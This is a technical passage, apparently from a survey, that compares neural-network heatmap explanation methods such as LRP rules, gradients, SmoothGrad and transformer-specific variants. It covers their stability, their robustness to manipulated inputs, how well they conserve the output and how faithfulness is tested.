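These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change, but they don't show that the z⁺-rule responds properly to the class. Binder and colleagues accept randomisation as a test of whether the parameters affect the heatmap at all. Their illustration on VGG-16 uses a composite method, with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers, so it isn't evidence for using the z⁺-rule in every layer.

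The random-logit test is less open to their objections because it changes only the class, not the network or the image. Noise can explain why gradient methods score low on it, but not why the z⁺-rule scores close to 1. Two classes share the same lower layers, so the heatmaps for a cat and a spaniel should be somewhat similar, but that hardly justifies a near-perfect match. The cosine test, which uses neither SSIM nor random weights, leads to the same conclusion.

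## How heatmaps change when the input changes slightly

Gradient-based heatmaps can change a lot when the input hardly changes, which is the opposite of the z⁺-rule's weakness, where heatmaps can stay almost the same when we compute them for a different class.

The 2015 comparison had no row for stability, but in their 2017 tutorial Montavon and colleagues made it one of two requirements for a good explanation. They call it explanation continuity: if two inputs are nearly equivalent, their heatmaps should be too. They measure it by the largest ratio of heatmap change to input change:

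max ‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂ over all pairs x ≠ x′

The numerator adds up the absolute changes in the scores, and the denominator is the ordinary distance between the inputs. If the heatmap jumps somewhere, the ratio has no upper limit, because two inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close together. The max-sensitivity of Yeh and colleagues uses a fixed search distance, so a jump gives it a large but finite value.

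### The maximum of two inputs

The tutorial's example is f = max(x₁, x₂) for non-negative inputs. A ReLU network can compute it as

f = 0.5 · max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 · max(0, x₂ − x₁) + 0.5 · max(0, x₁ + x₂)

At (1.01, 1), the three hidden neurons have activations of 0.01, 0 and 2.01, and the output is 1.01. The z⁺-rule gives them relevances of 0.005, 0 and 1.005. The first neuron passes its 0.005 to x₁, its only input with a positive weight. The third splits its 1.005 in proportion to the inputs, into 0.505 and 0.5. The heatmap is therefore (0.51, 0.50).

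At (1, 1.01), the first neuron is off and the second passes 0.005 to x₂, so the heatmap is (0.50, 0.51). The two inputs are only 0.014 apart, but the methods react very differently:

| Method | At (1.01, 1) | At (1, 1.01) | Heatmap change ÷ input change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 141 |
| Gradient × input | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) | 143 |
| z⁺-rule | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) | 1.4 |

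Moving the two points ten times closer together makes the first two ratios about ten times larger. The z⁺-rule's ratio is at most √2, or about 1.41, for any pair of non-negative inputs.

Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) does no better than gradient × input here, because it gives the same scores. The line from the origin to either point stays on one side of the diagonal x₁ = x₂, so the gradient is constant along it. The Shapley value with the same baseline gives exactly the z⁺-rule's scores, which is at least one independent argument for splitting the output almost evenly.

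Montavon and colleagues also moved a handwritten "2" across the input of a convolutional network and tracked the relevance in each quarter of the image. The network's output varied little, but the relevance scores from sensitivity analysis and Taylor decomposition varied strongly. Those from deep Taylor decomposition were reasonably continuous. The test used a single digit and relied on comparison by eye, but its result agrees with the calculation.

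### Why gradients jump

The gradient jumps at the boundaries between linear regions, where some ReLU neuron switches on or off.

In the small network f = h₁ + h₂, the neuron h₂ switches on at (1.75, 1), where its two inputs contribute 3.5 and −1 and its bias of −2.5 cancels them. When h₂ switches on, the gradient × input scores jump from (1.75, 1) to (5.25, 0), although the output is still 1.75. The scores change by 3.5 and −1, the same amounts that the inputs contribute to h₂. As Gibaru and Nyiri prove for LRP-0, the size of such a jump depends on these cancelling contributions and not on how far the input moved.

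LRP-0, which is the same method, goes wrong because it divides the relevance of h₂ by the neuron's total input. Both approach zero at the boundary, so x₁ still receives h₂ · 3.5/h₂ = 3.5. The z⁺-rule divides by only the positive contributions, which stay at 3.5, so x₁ receives h₂ · 3.5/3.5 = h₂, which shrinks to zero.

Under rules that allow negative relevance, scores can jump for another reason. In one of Gibaru and Nyiri's examples, a neuron switches on and makes the first negative contribution to the output neuron. With α = 2 and β = 1, the αβ-rule must send a full share of negative relevance through that neuron, however small its contribution. The scores of the two inputs and a bias change from (6, 2, 2) to (22, −16, 4).

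### A tiny amount of noise on VGG-16

Gibaru and Nyiri measured these effects on VGG-16 in November 2026 by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to 40 photographs. The noise was hundreds of times smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary digital image, and the median change in the output was 5 × 10⁻⁶. It still switched 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLU neurons on or off and changed which position held the largest value in 2,785 max-pooling windows.

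The LRP-0 heatmap changed by a median of 1.5%. The z⁺-rule's heatmap changed by 0.06%, and the heatmaps from two versions of the αβ-rule changed by 0.073% and 0.11%. A change of 1.5% would be hard to see, but it is very large for such weak noise. Jumps at ReLU boundaries are the obvious explanation. We can't tell from this experiment how the heatmaps would respond to realistic disturbances such as camera noise or compression.

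Max-pooling can make the heatmap from any of these rules jump, because Gibaru and Nyiri gave all the relevance in each window to its most active neuron (the winner). If we compute max(x₁, x₂) with one pooling neuron instead of three ReLU neurons, even the z⁺-rule's heatmap jumps from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01). The jump disappears only if the old and new winners pass their relevance to the inputs in the same proportions, or if the pooling neuron has no relevance to pass on. Neighbouring neurons in VGG-16 receive input from heavily overlapping patches, which probably explains why the z⁺ heatmap changed so little when thousands of winners changed.

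The training-free deep Taylor method avoids this jump by sharing relevance proportionally, but it gives relevance to neurons that lost the comparison and had no effect on the output.

### Manipulated heatmaps

Random noise is rarely the most damaging change to an image. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for changes of at most 8 brightness levels per pixel that kept the predicted label but altered the heatmap as much as possible. In one picture of a truck, they moved the focus of the heatmap to a cloud above the truck.

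One study tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs. When each pixel value was randomly raised or lowered by 8 levels, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000, although the overall shape of the heatmaps survived. Changes designed to disrupt the heatmaps had a far larger effect. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack, and a smaller test showed that deep Taylor decomposition was also vulnerable.

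A slight change to the input can change a heatmap a lot, partly because images have many pixels. If we move each input of a neuron by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the weighted sum changes by ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ|. With many inputs, this change can be large even if the change to each pixel is invisible, and it can move the neuron to a point where its gradient is quite different.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the heatmap match a target of their choice. They adjusted the image x′ to minimise

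‖R(x′) − target‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where g is the vector of all the network's outputs and γ sets the importance of keeping them constant. With this method, they gave a picture of a dog the heatmap of a cat, and produced a heatmap that spelled out a message saying it had been manipulated. They attacked six methods on VGG-16, using 100 images for each. No classification changed, and the outputs moved by only about 0.001.

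One of the six methods was LRP with the z⁺-rule in the upper layers and the zᴮ-rule in the first. Continuity therefore offers limited protection. A continuous heatmap can still change very steeply in some direction, and an attacker only needs to find that direction.

For gradients, Dombrowski and colleagues traced the problem to curvature. The inputs that share one output value form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output. They proved that the gradient's direction changes by at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. A ReLU network's surfaces have kinks, where the curvature is infinite.

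They therefore computed heatmaps with a smoother function in place of each ReLU:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

This β controls the sharpness of the bend and is unrelated to the αβ-rule. A smaller β lowers the bound on the curvature, and values around 1 worked well. Smoothing restored the original heatmaps of manipulated images, including LRP heatmaps, which the theorem doesn't cover. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed method, but with much less success.

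### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, which reduces jumps in the heatmap without changing the network. In the max example, the gradient is (1, 0) if x₁ is larger and (0, 1) if x₂ is larger. The averaged score of x₁ is the probability that x₁ is larger after we add noise. If the noise on each input has a standard deviation of 0.1, this probability is 0.53 at (1.01, 1) and 0.47 at (1, 1.01). The scores now change gradually, and the ratio of heatmap change to input change falls from 141 to 8. More noise would make the change even more gradual, but averaging also makes the scores less local, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes.

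These figures assume infinitely many copies. With 50 copies, the random error in each score is about 0.07, which is larger than the 0.06 difference between the two averages. Unless the software reuses the same noise, two runs on the same image give different heatmaps, so SmoothGrad gains stability but loses some uniqueness.

SmoothGrad takes more time than the softplus method. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, it usually needs 10 to 50 noisy copies of the input, while their softplus method needs only one forward and one backward pass. They proved that, for a single-layer network, the softplus gradient equals a SmoothGrad average over infinitely many copies, with noise whose distribution is close to normal. In deeper networks, the two only look similar. Combining SmoothGrad with integrated gradients is particularly slow, since using 200 steps along the path for each of 50 copies requires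 10,000 gradient evaluations.

It is less clear why SmoothGrad makes heatmaps of photographs look much better. *SmoothGrad* (2017) suggests that noisy gradients cause noisy heatmaps, but leaves open whether the noise affects some textures more than others.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) points out that averaging doesn't fix other faults of the underlying method either. If we add 1 to both inputs of the small network and adjust the biases to compensate, every neuron behaves as before. But gradient × input changes from (6, 0) to (9, 0), and averaging over noisy copies doesn't remove this difference.

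For images, Montavon and colleagues suggest a related trick for LRP. They shift the image by a few pixels in various directions, compute a heatmap for each version, shift the heatmaps back and average them. This reduces patterns that come from noisy filters or large step sizes in the first layer.

### What newer work adds

Later research has tried to make the network itself less curved. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) starts from a single neuron H(w · x), whose gradient is H′(w · x) · w. Between two inputs, this gradient changes by at most

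max |H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x − x′‖

so flatter activation functions and smaller weights both help. For softplus, max |H″| is β/4, while for a ReLU there is no finite value. The proposed remedy combines training on adversarial examples with smoothing of the network's internal feature maps.

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) extends the curvature theory to attacks that change the output slightly, and reduces curvature during training. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), replacing the ReLUs can make predictions worse, and explicit penalties on curvature are hard to apply to large networks. That paper instead proposes regularising the network implicitly through the way it is trained.

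Researchers have also become more careful about measurement. *FRInGe* (2026) tests ten random perturbations per image and acknowledges that such a search gives only a lower limit on the worst case. It also rescales all heatmaps to the same length before comparing them, so that a method can't look stable merely because its scores are small.

Rescaling makes a big difference in the results of Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. Their method, ERIG, follows a path from a baseline to the input like integrated gradients. At each step, it divides the change in the output among the pixels in proportion to exp(gᵢ²/τ), where gᵢ is the pixel's gradient and τ is a setting called the temperature. They tested it on six networks with 50 random perturbations for each of 100 images. These are the results for ResNet101, where lower is better:

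| Method | Largest absolute change | Largest relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.687 | 30.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 102.3 |
| ERIG, τ = 3 | 0.000086 | 1.07 |

The relative measure divides by the size of the heatmap and of the input. ERIG is about 8,000 times as stable as integrated gradients on the absolute measure but only 28 times as stable on the relative one. SmoothGrad is more stable than integrated gradients on the absolute measure but less stable on the relative one. Much of ERIG's lead on the absolute measure probably comes from spreading its scores over many pixels. A heatmap with a total relevance of 1 has a Euclidean length of 1 if all the relevance is on one pixel, but only 1/224 if it is spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image.

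### When a heatmap should change

A constant heatmap is perfectly stable, and requiring consistency as well does little to exclude uninformative heatmaps. A heatmap that spreads the output evenly over the inputs changes no faster than the output does. In the max example it is (0.505, 0.505) at both points, so it is more stable than the z⁺-rule. A stability row in the 2015 table would not have excluded the evenly spread heatmap.

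ERIG's heatmap approaches this useless one as τ grows, because all the weights become equal. Myana and colleagues found that raising τ kept reducing the noise in the heatmaps, but faithfulness and the match with the object's outline were best at an intermediate value, around τ = 3. They warn that stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Even at that setting, ERIG's average lead on faithfulness tests was only 0.44%, despite very large differences in stability.

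A large change in a heatmap can also be correct. Suppose an invisible change to an X-ray makes a network base the same diagnosis on a label in the corner instead of the lung. A heatmap that still highlighted the lung would be stable but wrong. Ghorbani and colleagues defend gradients on similar grounds, arguing that the gradient correctly describes how the network responds at each of the two inputs and that the network itself is fragile. In the max example, lowering x₂ at (1.01, 1) does nothing, so a gradient of zero for x₂ is correct, even though x₂ alone would have produced almost all of the output.

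Most stability scores can't distinguish a fragile heatmapping method from a fragile network. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) criticise these scores for largely ignoring how much the network's outputs differ between the original and changed inputs. They propose a stricter definition of similar inputs and use a generative network to produce inputs that meet it. Matching the outputs more closely is an improvement, but in the X-ray example the outputs would match perfectly even though the network used different evidence.

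The z⁺-rule's good result on VGG-16 also needs caution. In other tests by Gibaru and Nyiri, it ranked the pixels almost identically for the network's top two classes, so its heatmaps may be stable partly because they don't reflect what the upper layers compute.

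## Conservation and computing time in modern networks

In the 2015 comparison, the training-free method got a "yes" for both speed and consistency, but Montavon and colleagues had derived it for ReLU networks. Most large networks are now transformers, which multiply activations by each other, rescale them and allow them to be negative. Relevance propagation is still fairly fast in these networks, but keeping the heatmap's total equal to the output is much harder.

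### What each method costs

The following table compares the methods for a network with d inputs. If only the inputs need gradients, a backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass.

| Method | Work before the first heatmap | Work for each heatmap | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | none | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | activations for one image |
| Taylor decomposition at the nearest root | none | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per search step | activations for one image |
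| Deep Taylor, min-max | training the relevance models | 1 forward and about 1 backward pass | activations plus the relevance models |
| Deep Taylor, training-free | none | 1 forward and about 1 backward pass | activations for one image |
| Integrated gradients, m steps | none | m forward and m backward passes | activations for one image, or for m images if the steps run together |
| Removing inputs one at a time | none | d + 1 forward passes | no stored activations |

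The z⁺-rule needs slightly more computation than the table shows, because each layer also multiplies its inputs by the positive weights to get the denominators. By this count, it should take about one and a half times as long as gradient × input. Gibaru and Nyiri measured almost exactly this ratio on VGG-16 with an NVIDIA T1000, a small workstation graphics card. The z⁺-rule took 0.16 seconds per photograph, and LRP-0, which equals gradient × input on this network, took 0.11 seconds. Their αβ-rule took 0.26 seconds. Sinkhorn propagation took 22 seconds because of its repeated sweeps, and a version that includes negative contributions took 93 seconds.

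These figures allow a rough estimate for the slower methods. On the same card, integrated gradients with 50 steps would take about 5.5 seconds. Removing the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph one at a time would take around 45 minutes, while removing 196 square patches would take about 11 seconds. Processing several images together would shorten all of these times.

Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, timed several methods on consumer hardware, although they don't name the graphics card. One of these was DynamicLRP, their own version of LRP. They also measured peak memory on the card:

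| Network | Method | Iterations per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | gradient | 156.8 | 0.89 GB |
| VGG16 | SmoothGrad | 8.9 | 0.90 GB |
| VGG16 | LRP (Zennit library) | 29.4 | 1.4 GB |
| VGG16 | DynamicLRP | 21.8 | 2.3 GB |
| ViT-B/16 | gradient × input | 59.9 | 2.1 GB |
| ViT-B/16 | AttnLRP | 6.0 | 0.96 GB |
| ViT-B/16 | DynamicLRP | 9.7 | 1.6 GB |
| ViT-B/16 | integrated gradients | not measurable | over 12 GB |

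ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer that divides an image into 16 × 16 pixel patches. Integrated gradients exceeded the card's memory, probably because the software ran many steps at once. SmoothGrad also needs many passes but used hardly more memory than a single gradient, so the software must have processed its noisy copies a few at a time.

On VGG16, both versions of LRP were five to seven times slower than a plain gradient. The arithmetic can't explain the gap, so most of it is probably software overhead. On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP was ten times slower than gradient × input, although *AttnLRP* describes the method's cost as similar to that of a single backward pass. The documentation of LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, mentions an explicit but slow version, and Lee and Millan Arias don't specify which version they timed.

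### Products that gradient × input counts twice

A transformer represents its input as a list of vectors called tokens, one for each image patch or piece of a word. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of "value" vectors computed from all the tokens. The weights also depend on the input. The layer multiplies a "query" vector from one token by a "key" vector from another to get a score, then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

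Attention therefore multiplies activations by other activations, whereas the neurons in the 2015 theory multiply them only by fixed weights. The simplest example is

f = x₁x₂

At (3, 2), the output is 6 and the gradient is (2, 3). Gradient × input assigns 3 · 2 = 6 to the first input and 2 · 3 = 6 to the second. Each score makes sense by itself, because setting either input to zero would remove the entire output. But the scores add up to 12 because they count the same output of 6 twice.

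By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, if multiplying all the inputs by any positive t multiplies the output by tᵏ, the gradient × input scores add up to k · f(x). For a ReLU network without biases, k is 1, so the heatmap is conservative. For a product of two inputs, k is 2, so the scores add up to twice the output.

Giving each factor half of the relevance restores the sum and gives the heatmap (3, 3). Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give the same answer if the baseline is (0, 0). Treating one factor as a constant gives (6, 0) or (0, 6), which also conserves the sum but ignores one of the inputs.

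With three factors, the result of halving relevance at each product depends on the order of multiplication. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, x₃ gets half of the relevance and the others get a quarter each. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ gets half. Some transformers use linear attention, which has no softmax, so software can multiply queries, keys and values in either order. The values would get half of the relevance in one order and a quarter in the other, although the output is the same.

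### Softmax and normalization

Suppose an attention layer has two tokens with values of 4 and 0 and scores of 1.1 and 0. The softmax turns the scores into weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 3. Gradient × input assigns the values a total of 3, which is the whole output. But raising the first score would also raise the output, so the method assigns that score another 0.82. The score is the product of a query and a key, and each receives the full 0.82, so the total rises to 4.65.

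Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived a general formula for this excess. It depends on twice the covariance between the scores and values, weighted by attention. They expect the covariance to be nonzero in practice because the scores and values come from the same tokens.

The softmax also has no root point because its outputs are always positive. Even if both scores were zero, each token would have a weight of 0.5. Taylor decomposition therefore has no reference input at which the attention weight is zero.

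Layer normalization causes the opposite problem. It subtracts the mean of a token's features and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the features doesn't change the result, so k is 0 in Euler's theorem and the gradient × input scores add up to zero. For example, any pair of features in which the first is larger, such as (3, 1), becomes (1, −1), so the gradient is zero and the heatmap is blank.

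The layer adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Ali and colleagues proved that the fraction of relevance conserved is ε / (ε + variance). With ε = 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 1, only about a millionth is conserved.

The usual fix is to treat the standard deviation as a constant. In the example it is 1, so the first output becomes 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, and its relevance of 1 splits into 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂. The relevances again add up to the correct total, but they leave out each feature's effect on the standard deviation.

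Conservation also breaks when a method ignores learned position vectors, which most transformers add to each token to mark its place in the sequence. Some of the relevance belongs to these vectors, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers left them out.

### Activations with both signs

Many transformers use the GELU activation function instead of ReLU. GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, so a negative z gives a slightly negative output. At z = −1, the output is −0.16 and the slope is −0.08. Gradient × input therefore gives this neuron's input a score of +0.08, which has the wrong sign and size.

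We can fix this by replacing the slope with the ratio of output to input, which is 0.16 here. Multiplying the ratio by −1 gives the correct −0.16. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses such ratios to separate the contributions of cameras, radar and lidar in a driving system. The method stores the ratios and the normalization variances in one forward pass, then reuses them in a second to track each sensor's contribution.

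Using the ratio in LRP amounts to passing a neuron's relevance through its activation function unchanged. According to Arras and colleagues, early implementations for transformers omitted this step, so they fixed attention but not the layers between attention blocks.

Negative activations are a particular problem for the z⁺-rule. In the 2015 proof, a neuron without positive contributions was always inactive and had no relevance to pass on. But if a neuron adds up −1 and −2, its value is −3 and it can have relevance, which the z⁺-rule cannot redistribute because it uses only positive contributions.

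### AttnLRP and the value path

Ali and colleagues introduced the simplest repair for attention. They treat the attention weights as constants, so the output depends linearly on the values alone. In the two-token example, the first value gets all 3 units of relevance. Their method takes no longer than gradient × input, because the software can skip the gradient of the softmax. But the queries and keys receive no relevance, so the heatmap can't show why the first token got a weight of 0.75.

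As *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes, AttnLRP differs from this approach by also sending relevance through the softmax and the product of queries and keys. It gives each factor of a product half of the relevance. For the softmax, it uses a first-order Taylor expansion at the current scores:

Rᵢ = qᵢ · (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

Here qᵢ is a score, sᵢ is the attention weight it produces, and Rᵢ′ is the relevance that weight has received. In the example, the first value and the first weight get 1.5 each. The softmax passes 1.1 · (1.5 − 0.75 · 1.5) = 0.41 to the first score. The missing 1.09 belongs to the constant term of the Taylor expansion, which the rule doesn't distribute. The total is therefore 1.91 instead of 3.

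The individual relevances also depend on an arbitrary offset in the attention scores. If we add 5 to both attention scores, the weights and the output stay the same, but the relevances change from (0.41, 0) to (2.29, −1.88).

Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found in *HiLRP* that the softmax rule kept 29% of the relevance, while treating the attention weights as constants kept 82%. On the transformer ViT-B, the softmax rule was better at locating objects but more than doubled the conservation error. They concluded that the rule produces a contrast-enhanced picture rather than a decomposition of the output.

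Good results can still justify an approximation. *AttnLRP* reports more faithful heatmaps than competing methods on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers. In its question-answering test, which Lee and Millan Arias cite, the token assigned the most relevance was part of the answer 94% of the time.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements AttnLRP for forecasting models as gradient × input with modified derivatives. This takes one backward pass and doesn't need a special backward algorithm.

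### DynamicLRP

Implementations of AttnLRP need a modified copy of each supported model. DynamicLRP avoids this by working on the computation graph, the record of additions, multiplications and other basic operations that deep learning software keeps for computing gradients. It follows the graph backwards and applies one rule per operation, so a new architecture needs no new code if its operations already have rules.

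The graph stores only what the gradient requires. The derivative of a + b is 1 with respect to both terms, so the software doesn't keep a and b, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds a stored activation. It then recalculates a and b from that activation and sends the postponed relevance down the path it has already explored. In ViT-B/16, 224 of the 779 operations need a promise.

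Lee and Millan Arias prove that relevance passes through each operation exactly once, so running time grows with network size as it does for an ordinary backward pass. Memory use also depends on the number of promises, because each one must hold activations and relevances until it can finish.

Their rules are designed to conserve relevance at every operation, apart from small stabilizing constants. For an addition a + b, they divide the relevance between the two terms in proportion to |a| and |b|. This works for terms of any sign, but it makes a term that lowered the result appear to support it. Bach and colleagues had already objected to dividing relevance in proportion to absolute size in linear classifiers.

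DynamicLRP had rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, which included language, speech and image models. On the transformer ViT-B/16, it matched AttnLRP in a test that blurs the image step by step, starting with either the most or the least relevant patches. The area between the two resulting curves was 1.46 for both methods and about zero for gradient × input. DynamicLRP skipped the softmax in this test, which qualifies both its agreement with AttnLRP and the speed comparison. On VGG16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and the Zennit library's version of LRP scored 1.69. The paper's text and tables differ on which images the two networks received.

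In a question-answering test, the highest-scoring token was inside the model's own answer for 97.5% of questions with RoBERTa-large and 98.6% with Flan-T5-large. It was inside the correct answer for 93.7% and 95.1%, respectively. The test is easy to pass because the models choose the first and last tokens of the answer from the text, so a heatmap that marked only the chosen first token would score 100% against the model's answer.

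### HiLRP

Many newer vision transformers are hierarchical. They start with small patches and merge neighbouring ones as the image moves through the network, and some limit attention to local windows. Nishankar and colleagues reduce these designs to four types of operation:

- Linear maps use the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. Merging patches is also a linear map, because it joins the vectors of neighbouring patches and multiplies them by fixed weights.
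- Products of activations treat one factor as a constant. In attention, relevance flows only through the values.
- Normalizations and gates treat the divisor or gate as a constant.
- Operations that only rearrange activations, such as dividing them into windows, move the relevance along with them.

If every operation conserves relevance, any sequence of them does too. A network with a new type of operation needs one more rule, and the existing rules stay the same.

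They compared HiLRP with AttnLRP on 100 images, leaving AttnLRP without special rules for the hierarchical parts. The totals below are fractions of the network's output, so a conservative heatmap would have a total of 1. A hit means that the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object:

| Network | AttnLRP total | AttnLRP hits | HiLRP total | HiLRP hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 98% | 0.77 | 96% |
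| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 80% | 0.38 | 98% |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 84% | 0.13 | 96% |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 93% | 0.35 | 97% |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 89% | 0.16 | 96% |

We would expect the zeros if a normalization layer keeps its ordinary gradient. This can happen unnoticed when a software library defines its own version of the layer, so HiLRP stops if it finds a normalization layer without a rule. A heatmap with a total of zero can still have its brightest pixel on the object, so the hit rate doesn't reveal the error.

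HiLRP's own totals are far from 1. Nishankar and colleagues show that conservation is exact to machine precision for the operations on tokens, and they attribute the loss to the γ-rule in the first layers, between the tokens and the pixels. This distinction is useful for debugging, but a heatmap that accounts for 13% of the output is hardly a decomposition of it. The γ setting affects the total as well as the heatmap's appearance. On EfficientViT-B2, the total grows sharply as γ approaches zero.

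HiLRP takes one forward and one backward pass, however many layers the user inspects. It doesn't cover MobileViT-v2, which normalizes over the entire image, or state-space models, which process tokens through a recurrence instead of attention.

Relevance scores that sum exactly to the output may still assign little of it to the pixels if the sum includes biases. Gibaru and Nyiri counted biases as inputs on VGG-16, and all their rules conserved the output to within rounding error. But LRP-0 assigned 92% of the output to the biases, while the z⁺-rule assigned them only 16%.

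### ConvNeXt-Tiny

ConvNeXt-Tiny is a convolutional network with several features borrowed from transformers, including GELU activations and layer normalization. Each block adds its result to its input, and both can be negative. Gibaru and Nyiri tested their rules on this network in November 2026 with 200 photographs, treating the standard deviations in the normalization layers as constants.

The z⁺-rule lost a median of 45% of the output. The loss occurred where a block's input and result were both negative, so no positive contribution could receive the relevance. The corrected rule makes the heatmap conservative again by using the negative contributions when there are no positive ones. For example, a neuron that adds −1 and −2 passes one third of its relevance to the first input and two thirds to the second.

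They also tried a node-weighted rule, which chooses a different balance for each neuron. It divides the neuron's value by the largest value in its layer and uses the result as the share for positive contributions. The negative contributions get the rest. This rule also conserved the output, and it had the highest score in a blurring test like the one for DynamicLRP:

| Rule | Area between the curves |
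|---|---|
| Node-weighted | 0.249 |
| Corrected z⁺-rule | 0.216 |
| LRP-0 | 0.216 |
| Gradient × input | 0.063 |

LRP-0 is no longer equivalent to gradient × input in these networks, because it uses GELU's output-to-input ratio and treats standard deviations as constants. The rank correlation between their heatmaps was only 0.12. The corrected αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 was also conservative, but the absolute values of its scores summed to 21 times the output.

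Gibaru and Nyiri then blurred all but the top 10% of pixels under each rule. Of the photographs it had classified correctly, the network still recognized 47% with the node-weighted rule's pixels and 41% with the corrected z⁺-rule's.

The advantage may be specific to this network. On VGG-16, the node-weighted rule scored 0.419, slightly below the z⁺-rule's 0.431. The relevance it assigns is also hard to interpret as evidence, because contributions that lowered a neuron's value receive relevance of the same sign as those that raised it. If a neuron's value is a fifth of the largest in its layer, 80% of its relevance goes to the contributions that lowered its value.

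## Whether these properties predict faithfulness

A heatmap is faithful if its scores reflect what the network's output depends on. We can prove that a method is consistent and time how fast it runs, but testing faithfulness requires changing the inputs and measuring how the output changes. These tests have their own problems, which limit what we can learn from them about the 2015 properties.

### Deletion and insertion curves

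The most common test is deletion:

1. Compute the heatmap and sort the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top few per cent with a neutral value, such as grey, and record the network's score for the class.
3. Continue down the list until no original pixels remain.
4. Plot the score against the fraction of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

In the deletion test, if the top pixels matter, the network's score drops early and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is good. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko popularised both tests in *RISE* (2018). They argued that human judgement can't show whether a heatmap is correct, because a network may rely on features that people would not.

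In the small network f = h₁ + h₂, the output at (2, 1) is 2.5. Replacing x₁ with 0 lowers the output to 0, while replacing x₂ with 0 leaves it at 2.5, so a heatmap does well if it ranks x₁ first. Sensitivity analysis (9, 0), gradient × input (6, 0) and the z⁺-rule (1.83, 0.67) all rank x₁ first, so their curves are identical, although only the z⁺-rule's heatmap is consistent.

The curves depend only on the order of the pixels, and any order can come from a consistent heatmap. We can subtract the lowest score from all the scores and rescale them so they add up to f(x). This turns (9, 0) into (2.5, 0), which is consistent and has the same deletion curve. Consistency alone therefore can't raise or lower a deletion score. Consistent methods could still do better in practice if their derivations produce better orders.

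Deletion and insertion often favour different methods. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports these areas for ImageNet:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, ε-rule | 0.014 | 0.28 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.014 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.029 | 0.27 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.033 | 0.34 |
| RISE | 0.044 | 0.50 |

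RISE, from the paper of the same name, covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages them, weighted by the network's output, which gives smooth heatmaps. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp heatmaps score better on deletion, and spread-out ones score better on insertion because they restore more secondary information along with the main evidence. LRP is therefore among the best or the worst methods in the table, depending on whether we use deletion or insertion.

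### What to put in place of a deleted pixel

An image with grey holes is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the output may fall because the image is unfamiliar, even if the missing pixels contained little evidence. The choice of replacement value can also reverse a result. If we replace inputs of the small network with 3 instead of 0, the output rises to 5.5 when we replace x₁ and to 4 when we replace x₂. Heatmaps that rank x₂ first now score better on the deletion test.

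The deletion test in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) replaces 1.8% of the pixels at a time with a heavily blurred version, which keeps the images closer to natural ones than grey would. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), switching from grey to blur with the same masks raised the similarity between the network's representations of the masked and original images from 0.740 to 0.918 on ten images. The increase is probably due partly to the masks having been optimised with blur and partly to the coarse shapes that remain visible in a blurred image.

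Generative models can fill the holes with realistic content, but the quality varies. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) compares four such models for a seal detector. Two often gave unrealistic or incomplete fills, and Stable Diffusion was the most reliable when judged by eye. A realistic fill could also add new evidence for the class whose evidence the test is meant to remove.

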